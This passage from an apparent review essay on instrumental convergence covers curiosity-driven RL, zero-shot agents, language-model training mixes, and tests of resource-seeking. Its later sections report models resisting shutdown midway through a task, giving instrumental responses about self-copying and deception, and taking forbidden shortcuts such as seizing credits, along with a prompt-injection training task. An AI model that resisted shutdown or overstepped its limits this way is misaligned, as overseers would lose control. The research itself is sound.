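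A method based on mutual information may learn skills that differ only trivially, because a small difference between states is enough to tell two skills apart. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a more recent family of methods that replaces mutual information with a measure of how far apart the skills' states are, which encourages wider exploration. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), one of these methods, METRA, measures distance by the time needed to get from one state to another, and can learn to move simulated bodies from camera images. That paper's own agent, Wayfarer, learns its skills while pursuing the task instead of in a separate pretraining phase, so they depend on the task from the beginning.

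### What a set of skills can prepare for

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether skills learned this way are enough for any later task. They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The distributions that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward function, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward function.

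The mutual information between skills and states is the average difference between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution over all skills. Maximising it pushes the skills' distributions as far from that average as possible, so they end up at corners of the set of achievable distributions. Every skill is therefore the best policy for some task.

However, the skills don't cover every task. The method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, except in special cases where too many corners are equally far from the average. Asking for more skills produces duplicates, and in one example with three states, the method finds only two skills. The polytope can have up to A^S corners, so with 10 states and four actions, there could be about a million potentially optimal policies, and the method would typically find at most 10 of them. Picking the best skill from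 the repertoire can therefore give a poor result on many tasks.

The skills are more useful as a starting point for further learning. Eysenbach and colleagues suppose that after the reward arrives, the agent moves from a starting distribution ρ to a new distribution ρ\*, and pays a total of

(best possible return − return under ρ\*) + KL(ρ\* ‖ ρ),

where the last term measures how far the agent has moved. They prove that the starting distribution with the lowest payment on the worst possible reward function is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information.

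In the four-room example, counting only the final room, this average puts the agent in each room a quarter of the time. The best starting point therefore sends it to the hub 75% of the time. If a task then gives a reward of R for reaching L, the agent that minimises the total payment enters L with probability

e^R / (e^R + 3).

This is 48% for R = 1 and 98% for R = 5. The initial bias towards the hub is strong when the reward is small compared with the penalty for changing, and almost disappears when the reward is large.

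This agent changes its distribution over states directly. Real learning algorithms can only do so by changing the parameters of a network, and they need to explore to find out what each change does, so Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised. The result also concerns the worst task, not the average one. A developer who knew that most later tasks would reward L could choose a better starting point than the average of the skills.

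### Curiosity and survival in games

An agent can learn to avoid dying even though no task rewards survival. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no reward except curiosity:

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a).

The agent sees x, takes action a, and then sees x′. The function φ turns an image into a shorter description. A separate network learns to predict φ(x′) from x and a, and the agent receives more reward when the prediction is worse. In most Atari games, agents trained on this reward scored more points than an agent acting at random, although the reward did not include the game score.

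Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that tells an agent an episode has ended. With that signal, an agent that earns a little reward at every step learns to survive because dying ends the reward. In the game Breakout, a constant reward for being alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, dying is an ordinary transition back to the start of the game.

The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, breaking more bricks produces more complicated patterns, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall. If an agent needs 200 steps to get from the beginning back to an unfamiliar part of a game, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the curiosity reward there is worth only 13% of what it was worth before the agent died.

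This is the clearest case in this literature of an agent learning to protect itself without being rewarded for it. But the agents had a single objective, and survival helped them meet it because death led to familiar states. In a game where dying opened an unfamiliar level, the same reward would favour dying. Burda and colleagues write that the agent should avoid death "only if it is boring". In Turner and colleagues' theorems, the reason to avoid a final state depends instead on how many other long-run outcomes the agent could reach.

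Curiosity can also produce behaviour that looks like competence for other reasons. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. In Super Mario Bros., agents that trained on larger batches of experience discovered 11 levels. In a few games, though, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because people design games to lead players to new things, so the result may not carry over to environments without that design.

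They also built a maze containing a television that changed channel at random when the agent pressed a button. Its unpredictability greatly slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The television would add little to empowerment, because the agent can decide whether to press the button but not which channel appears. Curiosity rewards states that are hard to predict, and these may offer the agent no useful choices.

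### Policies for rewards given at test time

The methods described so far need more planning or training when a task arrives, whereas zero-shot reinforcement learning does most of that work in advance. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) requires the agent to learn without rewards and then to need no planning or fine-tuning at test time. Researchers now often call such agents behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that trains on reward-free data from a fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of reward functions.

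The older approach uses successor features. Suppose a list of features φ(s) describes each state, and a task's reward is a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), the successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals it can expect to collect:

ψ(s, a) = expected sum of φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …

The policy's value on the task is then ψ(s, a)·z. Suppose the features are distance covered and energy used, and a running policy has expected totals of 20 and 50. If the reward is 1 per unit of distance minus 0.1 per unit of energy, the policy is worth 20 − 5 = 15. If the energy penalty is 0.5 instead, the policy is worth 20 − 25 = −5. The agent can calculate both values without running again. In the full method, the network also takes z as an input and learns a different policy for each z. Given some states with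 their rewards, the agent finds z by regression and passes it to the network.

Successor features only help with rewards that the features can express. Forward-backward methods, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), learn suitable features as well. They start from the successor measure, which *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the discounted number of visits that a policy makes to each set of states. This is close to the visit distribution in Turner and colleagues' theorems. The method learns two networks, F and B, whose product approximates it:

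visits to s′ after action a in state s, under policy π_z ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′).

F describes where the policy leads from a state, and B describes how to reach a state. Given a new reward function r, the agent computes z as the average of r(s)B(s) over the training data. In state s, it then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

Such an agent has both knowledge and a repertoire of policies, because its network stores information about where policies lead and selects among them. Like any agent that knows its task before it acts, it has no option value to preserve.

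The word "reward-free" is slightly misleading here, because the algorithm draws many values of z during training and improves the policy for each. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the approach "pseudo reward-free". The algorithm is training on many tasks, which are set by the designer's choice of distribution for z instead of a list.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) makes the connection explicit by defining the objective as expected performance over a distribution of later tasks. It shows how to optimise this objective for several distributions. One is white noise, where rewards in different states are independent. This is about as close as practical training comes to the independent random rewards used to illustrate POWER. Others reward reaching a goal or a random combination of goals. Some distributions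 that reward many states at once lead to very narrow features, so the paper suggests mixing several kinds of distribution. The agent's preparation therefore depends on a task distribution even when it trains without any real tasks.

The same paper also points out that when z cannot distinguish two reward functions, both get the same policy, so the agent in effect maximises their average reward, as a task-blind agent does. If the representation gave L and X the same vector, the agent would follow one policy for both tasks and reach at most one of the rooms. Going to the hub would not help, because the agent would learn nothing there that told the tasks apart. A representation that is too small therefore makes the agent partly task-blind without giving it a reason to wait.

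### Recent results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have improved these methods and explored simpler alternatives. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved zero-shot performance by replacing the usual F and B networks with more expressive ones based on attention. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) used a simpler method, which learned features by predicting the description of the next state and added a penalty to stop the features from becoming too alike. The resulting agents were competitive with those that estimate successor measures. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposed a simpler one-step version of the forward-backward method.

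Researchers have also extended the methods from the small grids in earlier proofs to humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains one network to control a humanoid, and a user can then prompt the network with a reward function or a motion to follow. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists other uses, including imitating a few demonstrations and adapting quickly to a new task.

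These agents can share tendencies that come from their data. During training, BFM-Zero keeps its policies close to recorded human movement, so they should move like humans whatever the reward. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* warns that biased value estimates can reduce learning to imitation of the data. If such an agent lingered in places with many options, one would have to check whether the people or programs that produced the data had done so too.

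### When a task arrives

The methods differ in what they leave behind and in what happens to it once somebody specifies a task.

| Method | Main product | Effect of giving the agent a task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-free exploration | Knowledge | A planner computes a new policy from the records |
| State-entropy maximisation | Data, and a policy that spreads its visits | Another method can learn the task from the data |
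| DIAYN | A repertoire | The developer picks a skill and trains it further |
| Forward-backward methods | Knowledge and a repertoire | The reward selects a policy |
| Empowerment | A habit of staying where many states are within reach | The habit competes with the task while the bonus remains |
| Curiosity | A habit of seeking what is hard to predict | The habit competes with the task while the bonus remains |

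Even a small bonus for keeping options open can outweigh the task reward. Suppose an agent in the hub knows that its task is to reach X for a reward of 1, but its developer has left in a bonus of β per step for each bit of one-step empowerment. The hub has 2 bits, so staying there forever is worth 2β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this exceeds 1 whenever β is above 0.005, and the agent never enters X. The reward function treats a means as an end, which is the mistake Marklund and colleagues describe.

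The bonus that Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli derived for an agent that learns its task late avoids this problem because it disappears when the human reveals the task. An empowerment bonus stays the same whether or not the agent knows its task, unless the developer removes it.

Curiosity bonuses can help an agent with a task when reward is hard to find. They usually shrink as the agent learns to predict its surroundings. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, Burda and colleagues' agents never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, while agents with both rewards usually learned to reach it every time. A small curiosity bonus also raised the score in four of five Atari games with rare rewards. In these cases, exploring helped the agents find the reward, so curiosity mostly did not conflict with the task.

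If the developer removes the bonus and continues training on the task alone, the habit persists unless training corrects it. Discounting or a length penalty should teach an agent to enter X without first waiting in the hub. Without either, an agent that enters X just before the time limit still earns the full reward, so nothing in training penalizes the delay. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training, so a habit from pretraining could plausibly survive in this way. Burda and colleagues moved curious agents from one Mario level to another but kept the curiosity reward in both. Their experiment therefore shows that what the agents had learned could transfer, but it doesn't test whether a habit outlasts its reward.

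## Whether real training mixes share resources and structure

The designer of a zero-shot agent chooses which reward functions it trains on, and developers of language-model agents make a similar choice when they build training tasks. Several developers of open-weight models also publish descriptions of their tasks. Companies that keep their models closed may use different mixes.

### What developers train agents on

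*Kimi K2* (Moonshot, July 2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) gives the number of agent tasks of each kind.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 29% | Real code from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Real programming notebooks |
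| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | 1,827 synthetic environments |

The counts don't show how often training sampled each kind, which is the other half of a task distribution.

DeepSeek built the software tasks from problems that programmers had reported and the changes that fixed them. A task qualified only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure topic and wrote a question, and other agents tried to answer it. DeepSeek kept the question if the reference answer proved correct and all the others wrong.

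An automated agent created the synthetic environments, including their data, tools and scoring programs. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction and stays within price limits. Finding such a plan is hard, but a short program can check it.

Other mixes have a similar range. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages, thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions built from over two million web pages. Its developers also trained a specialist in making slides, scored partly on how the slides looked when displayed. NVIDIA used 21 environments and 37 datasets for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), covering mathematics, formal proofs, science, safety, long documents and tool use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists office work and search as well. The newest report in the series, *Nemotron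 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), adds 2,847 programming olympiad problems, each scored 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, and an environment where the agent answers questions from company filings.

Researchers can now generate environments in bulk. *Tmax* (2026) provides 13,565 for command-line work. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 for visual reasoning, each a program that generates as many puzzles as training needs, at ten levels of difficulty. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning in several domains. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the agent training ran in 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers).

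### How far the mix matches the idealisation

A real training mix is more like a collection of separate environments than one environment with many reward functions. In a competition maths problem, the model has only its own reasoning and perhaps a Python tool, while in a software task it has files and a command line. In GLM-5's training, each kind of task ran as a separate service with its own tools and scoring.

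In all these tasks, the model reads text, writes text and sometimes calls a tool. An action that helps across the whole mix therefore has to be fairly abstract, such as reading the available material before acting or checking an answer before submitting it. Tasks of the same kind have much more in common. For example, thousands of software environments offer a file system and a command line, and each requires a different change to the code. These software tasks come close to meeting the first condition, that tasks share an environment and differ mainly in what they reward.

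Real training mixes spread reward very unevenly across outcomes. Hidden tests accept a narrow set of programs, and no developer adds a matching task that rewards breaking the software. The mixes therefore lack the symmetry in Turner and colleagues' theorems, so any general benefit from keeping options open has to come from steps the tasks happen to share. Most tasks also have a natural end, such as the tool call that submits the plan in the trip-planning task.

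The trip request states every requirement at the start, so the agent gains nothing by keeping other plans open. NVIDIA's instruction-following tasks for Nemotron 3 Ultra include conversations where the instructions change midway. These are closer to the setting Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli studied, where the agent learns its objective late, and they could favour work that is easy to revise.

Developers commonly filter out training tasks that a model can solve without tools, which makes resources look more valuable than they are in ordinary use. GLM-5's developers discarded a search question if a model without tools answered it correctly in any of eight attempts. A question that such a model gets right 30% of the time has a 0.7⁸, or about 6%, chance of passing this filter. NVIDIA likewise trained an image specialist on questions that were nearly impossible without image tools. These filters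 remove the tasks that could teach a model not to use a tool when it is unnecessary. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' key maze, agents kept hoarding keys until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys.

Other parts of the mix only partly make up for this. A maths problem can teach a model to decline a tool only if it comes with an optional one, such as Python. Nemotron 3 Super's training included the same competition problems with and without Python.

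### Separate specialists, merged later

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a single training run that optimised several environments together, as the argument from many tasks assumes. NVIDIA began the same way with Nemotron 3 Ultra, but found that as the number of environments grew, each one contributed few samples to an update. It then trained more than ten specialist models and merged their abilities into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describe training a separate expert for each domain and then merging the experts.

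The merger uses on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that domain gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then adjusts the student's probability for the token according to

log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the result is log 3, or about 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If they give it the same probability, the result is 0 and the token isn't pushed in either direction. Neither update depends on the task's own reward.

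Each specialist therefore learns what earns reward on average across its own domain, and the student learns an average of the specialists' behaviour. Distillation would reinforce a habit on every kind of prompt if all the specialists shared it, but a habit that earns reward only in software work would be reinforced only on software prompts and would spread further only if the network generalised it. For most agent tasks, NVIDIA's student also took single turns during distillation instead of completing whole episodes, so the later benefit of a preparatory step affects the student only if the specialist has already learned to favour that step.

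Nemotron 3.5 Super is a rare case where the developer published the frequencies. In the first stage of distillation, 35% of prompts went to the agent specialist, 25% to the reasoning specialist, 20% to a specialist in chat and human preferences, and 15% to the image-tool specialist. The remaining 5% went to a frozen copy of the student to discourage the student from drifting.

GLM-5's developers trained one model in successive stages, for reasoning, agent work and general quality. Optimising for one aim after another can weaken earlier abilities, so they ended by distilling from the earlier stages' checkpoints. A habit learned in one stage could fade in the same way unless later tasks or distillation maintained it.

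### What developers wipe or withhold

Besides resetting the sandbox after an attempt, some developers remove information from it before the attempt starts. A software project's public history often contains the fix that the agent is supposed to write. Before each attempt, Nemotron 3 Ultra's developers made the project look like a fresh download from the time of the problem report and deleted all later history so that the agent could not recover it. They also blocked commands that would fetch the history over the network.

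An agent can also lose information during an attempt. NVIDIA trained its search specialist on examples where the software discards earlier search results once the record of the attempt grows too long. Gathering a lot of material early helps there only if the agent uses it, or saves the important part, before the software discards it.

### Eight candidate resources

The table covers the main instrumental resources. Its entries are inferences from developers' descriptions of their tasks, since the developers did not measure the payoffs directly.

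| Resource | Where it exists | Does more raise the score? | What happens at a reset | Does the same behaviour obtain it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and tokens | Every task | Often, up to the limit | The agent gets a new allowance | Saving them works widely, but agents can rarely get more |
| Information | Search, software, office and document tasks | Yes, until the agent has what it needs | The record goes, though the network may have learned some of it | Partly, since looking before acting works with many tools |
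| Files and tools | Most agent tasks, some maths and image tasks | Up to a point, but the developer supplies them | The developer restores the original set | Partly, since command lines are alike and other tools differ |
| Credentials | Usually built into the supplied tools | Rarely, if the tools already give enough access | The original access returns | Rarely, since each system has its own |
| Computing power | Sandboxes whose size the developer sets | Sometimes, when time is short | The original allotment returns | Rarely |
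| Money | Prices and accounts in travel, finance and office tasks | No, it is usually a limit or a figure to report | The figures return to their starting values | No |
| Other agents' help | Tasks where the agent can create helpers | Yes, if the work divides into parts | The helpers go, but the agent can create new ones | Only where the software allows it |
| Continued operation | Every task with several steps | Yes, until the work is done | A new attempt starts anyway | Yes, by not stopping early |

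Money is the clearest example of a resource that matters in the world but has little value in training. In the trip-planning task, if the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurant meals together must cost less than 350 yuan. The checking program only tests whether the plan respects the limit, so a plan that leaves 300 yuan unspent scores the same as one that leaves 3.

Extra time helps on a wider range of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained under a length constraint, and its developers report that performance improved when they removed it. The agent can choose how much time to use, up to a limit the developer sets.

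Continuing to operate helps on almost every long task, but only as a means of finishing. NVIDIA added conversations with chains of dependent steps to Nemotron 3 Ultra's training mix to discourage the model from stopping too soon. When its software specialist ran out of turns or time, NVIDIA excluded the attempt from the update. Excluding unfinished attempts can favour long preparation. Suppose attempts that start with preparation run out of time half the time and succeed in 80% of the remaining cases, while direct attempts always finish and succeed 60% of the time. If running out of time scored 0, preparing would average 0.4 and working directly 0.6. If unfinished attempts are excluded, the average for preparing rises to 0.8, while the average for working directly stays at 0.6.

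### Training an agent to use helpers

Moonshot deliberately trained for one of these resources. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a main agent can create subagents and give them parts of a task. Without encouragement, the main agent tended to settle into doing everything itself, so the developers used the reward

λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (score on the task).

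The middle term was meant to stop the agent from collecting the bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fell to zero during training, so by the end the policy was optimized only for the task score. This avoids permanently rewarding a means as if it were an end.

The developers also chose tasks that were hard for one agent to finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts never told the agent to delegate. Instead, the developers used the argument from many tasks as a design method, relying on the task mix to make delegation worthwhile. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose gradually during training, but because of the early bonus, these gains can't be credited to the task mix alone. On wide searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy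 and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%.

The step limit counts only the slowest subagent in each group. If a question needs eight searches of five steps each, one agent working alone takes 40 steps. A main agent that spends one step creating eight subagents takes 1 + 5 = 6 steps. If it creates 16 subagents and half of them duplicate the others' work, the count is still 6. Under this limit, creating more subagents than needed therefore carries no penalty unless the extra ones slow the work down or worsen the result. Moonshot doesn't report how often the trained agent created subagents it didn't need.

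### What carries over to new environments

The network could carry into another environment either a skill, such as knowing how to search a file store, or a habit of searching whether or not the task requires it.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, provide the most direct evidence on transfer. They work at Surge AI, which built the datasets. They trained the same starting model separately on each of five datasets and compared each result with the original. One run used questions about PDF documents, with tools for viewing pages, searching and running Python. Another placed the agent in simulated companies with mail, chat, calendars and files. They tested the models from these two runs on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks from another group.

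| Result on AutomationBench | Document training, before and after | Tool-use training, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the task | 13.5% → 21.5% | 14.8% → 27.5% |
| Never read the spreadsheets or file store, on tasks with a spreadsheet | 27.5% → 11.7% | 24.4% → 7.2% |
| Never opened the inbox or chat | 71.5% → 56.8% | 74.3% → 41.2% |
| Broke at least one of the task's rules | 34.7% → 40.0% | 37.3% → 32.5% |

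The starting figures differ slightly because the two runs used separate deployments of the original model.

The document-trained model had never used office software during this training, but it looked for information more often than the original model. In one task, the models had to convert invoices to dollars at the latest exchange rates and log them in a tracker. The original model didn't find the tracker, used rates it remembered, and logged the wrong amounts in a new spreadsheet. The trained model kept looking, found the tracker and the dated rates in the file store, and used them.

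The document-trained model also broke rules more often. Its training rewarded correct answers and included no mail or company records it could damage. In the tool-use training, an unrequested side effect reduced the reward to zero or below. The tool-use model passed more tasks than the document-trained one but broke fewer rules than before, so greater activity alone doesn't explain the difference. The penalty is a likely cause, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

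Reading a spreadsheet usually made sense on these tasks. Mehta and Chen did not count how often the models read irrelevant material, so the results show that the models learned a transferable skill of finding information, but not whether they also learned to look for it needlessly.

A skill may be useless without the resource it depends on. Training on charts raised the score on one chart benchmark by 11.2 percentage points when the model could crop images and run code, and by 0.2 points when it could not. The coding run gained 6.3 points on a command-line benchmark with the software it had trained with, but 1.6 points with different software, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

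Other developers report broader gains. Tmax's training on command-line tasks improved results on software repair and competition mathematics. In Kimi K2.5, reinforcement learning on images raised scores on three text benchmarks by about two points each. After distillation, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 54.0% on a command-line benchmark, against 50.0% for its specialist teacher. NVIDIA suggests that the model may have drawn on what it learned from office work. But these scores measure ability, and they don't show whether a model tends to gather or preserve anything.

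There is also slight evidence that habits carry over to tasks where they do harm. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on tool benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in, but it often checked its work redundantly, which made its attempts so long that they exceeded its context limit. Checking is useful on many kinds of task, so this is roughly what the argument would predict for a widely rewarded habit. DeepSeek doesn't show that its task mix caused the behaviour, or compare that mix with a narrower one.

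Mehta and Chen found another case when they trained a model on requests with many detailed constraints. The model learned to avoid formatting that a strict reader might reject. When asked to indent each line further than the one before, it more often put the lines in a code block, whose unindented markers broke the pattern. The share of attempts that met this constraint fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

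### Tasks that penalise excess or reward stopping

Some parts of the mix push against gathering and persistence, though several of the penalties are mild. For NVIDIA's video specialist, a correct answer earns full reward with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The reward then falls steadily to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there, so this penalty gives the model no further reason to stop after that point. If short reasoning gives the right answer 80% of the time, longer reasoning earns more reward on average whenever it raises accuracy above 0.80/0.95, or about 84%.

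The image-tool specialist lost reward for repeating a tool call or writing one incorrectly, which discourages waste. But nearly every question in its training set required the tools, so it could learn not to crop the same image twice without learning to recognise when it needed no tools.

NVIDIA also rewarded Nemotron 3 Ultra's specialist in factual accuracy for declining to answer when uncertain. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns *a*, the model should decline when its chance of being right is below *a*. During training, NVIDIA adjusted the reward for declining to balance accuracy against invented answers. The score on a test of how well models avoid inventing answers rose from 46.3% before the specialists' abilities were merged to 78.7% afterwards. Rewarding a model for declining teaches it to stop without a result, although an agent with a search tool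 might do better by looking further.

In another set of tasks, the reward depends on leaving an available tool unused. The user makes a harmless request, and the agent has to read something like a support ticket or a case summary. The text contains a hidden instruction from an attacker to use a different, sensitive tool, for example to change records or send out data. The agent passes if it does not make the call the attacker wanted. The check covers only that call, so it would miss other unrequested uses of the same tool.

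Mehta and Chen's tool-use tasks have a broader penalty, because any unrequested side effect can cancel the reward for completing the work. Gaining extra access or changing a setting would lower the score whenever the judge noticed it and counted it as a side effect. Reading more of the company's messages would not lower the score, and on many tasks it would help the agent find the rules it had to follow.

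Blocking an action teaches less than penalising it. When NVIDIA's filter stops the software agent from downloading a project's later history, the agent loses a turn but can carry on. Because the download never succeeds, training never reinforces it, but the agent gets the same reward for a correct fix whether or not it attempted the download. An agent that later works without the filter has had little training in avoiding the download.

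## Tests of language models for resource-seeking and option-keeping

A training mix shows what training could reinforce, but finding out what a model learned requires tests. Researchers have put language models in situations where they could gain resources or access, or avoid shutdown, although nobody asked them to. When a model does so, there are at least four possible explanations:

- It has a general drive, learned from many tasks.
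- It is pursuing the task at hand, and the behaviour helps with that task.
- It is imitating human text, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off.
- The wording of the test suggested the behaviour or left the instructions unclear.

Each explanation suggests a different comparison.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| General drive | The usefulness of the resource | The model takes it even when it is useless |
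| Pursuit of the task | The usefulness of the resource | The model stops taking it when it is useless |
| Imitation | The stage of training | The behaviour appears before reinforcement learning |
| Wording | The phrasing, with the same incentives | The rate changes a great deal |

A model that takes a useless resource could be imitating, so evidence for a learned drive also requires comparing the model before and after training.

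### Before and after reinforcement learning

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Comparing models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning if the models also differ in size, data or developer.

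*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 16 saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The first copy had trained on example responses, and the second had also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. The rest came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. Each copy responded to all 76 scenarios, and GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour. The table gives the results for some of the copies.

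| Stage | Share of responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferences | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38% | 28–50% |
| Step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 38% | 28–49% |
| Step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 12% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise during reinforcement learning followed by a decline. Most of the rise came earlier, during preference training, and the peak at step 200 could be noise, since the rates at steps 175 and 275 were 34% and 38%. The decline is better supported. Between the first copy and the final model, 13 scenarios went from instrumental to not instrumental and only 3 went the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model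 from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22%.

If any reinforcement learning on many tasks strengthened a general drive, we would expect the opposite result. However, a model has little to gain from acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown when it solves a maths or coding problem with a checkable answer, so the argument from many tasks hardly applies to this training. The 25% rate before reinforcement learning must have another source, such as imitation or the wording of the scenarios. One scenario about a climate conference prompts the model to describe steps that people might not immediately notice.

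Every copy saw the same scenarios, so wording alone can't explain the changes between copies, though training may have changed how strongly the model responded to suggestive wording. The measurements are also rough. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at step 200. Responses were capped at 1,024 tokens, so if later copies reasoned longer, more of their responses may have ended before reaching a plan.

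Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested the effect of wording by adding one of two short endings to every scenario given to six versions of Qwen3. One ending told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden.

| Version of Qwen3 | Instrumental responses, first ending | Instrumental responses, second ending |
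|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 72% | 4% |
| 4B, reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| 30B, base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 3% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73% | 4% |

The first ending comes close to instructing the model to behave instrumentally, so part of the difference comes from models following instructions. Hoscilowicz reports no rates for scenarios without an added ending, so the study doesn't show what the models do by default. The base models had no training to follow instructions but still gave many instrumental responses, which suggests that learning to predict text can be enough to produce them.

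### Shutdown partway through a task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) tested whether language models would resist being shut down. They gave thirteen models, each able to run commands, a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of runs.

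Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with their current task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explained much of this. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In a similar setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs when it was warned that it might be shut down and should allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then specified that shutdown took priority over the maths and that complying meant requesting the next problem. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they told the model it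 would be wiped and replaced. The same instructions removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

They also tested the models without the clarification, moving the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This comparison separates pursuit of the task from a drive to keep running, because only pursuit of the task should stop once the task is finished. Gemini never refused in 1,000 runs, so its true refusal rate in this setup is probably below 0.3%.

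Task pursuit and unclear wording together explain these results well. But Omohundro's argument also describes ordinary task pursuit, since his chess robot resists being switched off only because that would stop it from playing chess. The explanation is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that training has made survival valuable to these models on every task. The clarified instructions also can't rule out a weak preference for staying on, which a clear instruction may simply outweigh.

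Thorstad adds that one study of one kind of task is a weak basis for predicting resistance where the stakes are catastrophic. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the wider literature in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and gave no study their highest rating for how well its results would carry over to real use.

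### Making a shortcut useless

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the clearest test of whether usefulness matters. Ten models did seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget, finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down, or submitting a job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which might involve taking another team's credits or interfering with a shutdown control. Every model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs in all.

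The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table breaks this down by version, using counts calculated from the published total and differences.

| Version | Shortcut allowed? | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 4 |
| With monitoring | No | 6 |
| With a vague policy | Unclear | 14 |
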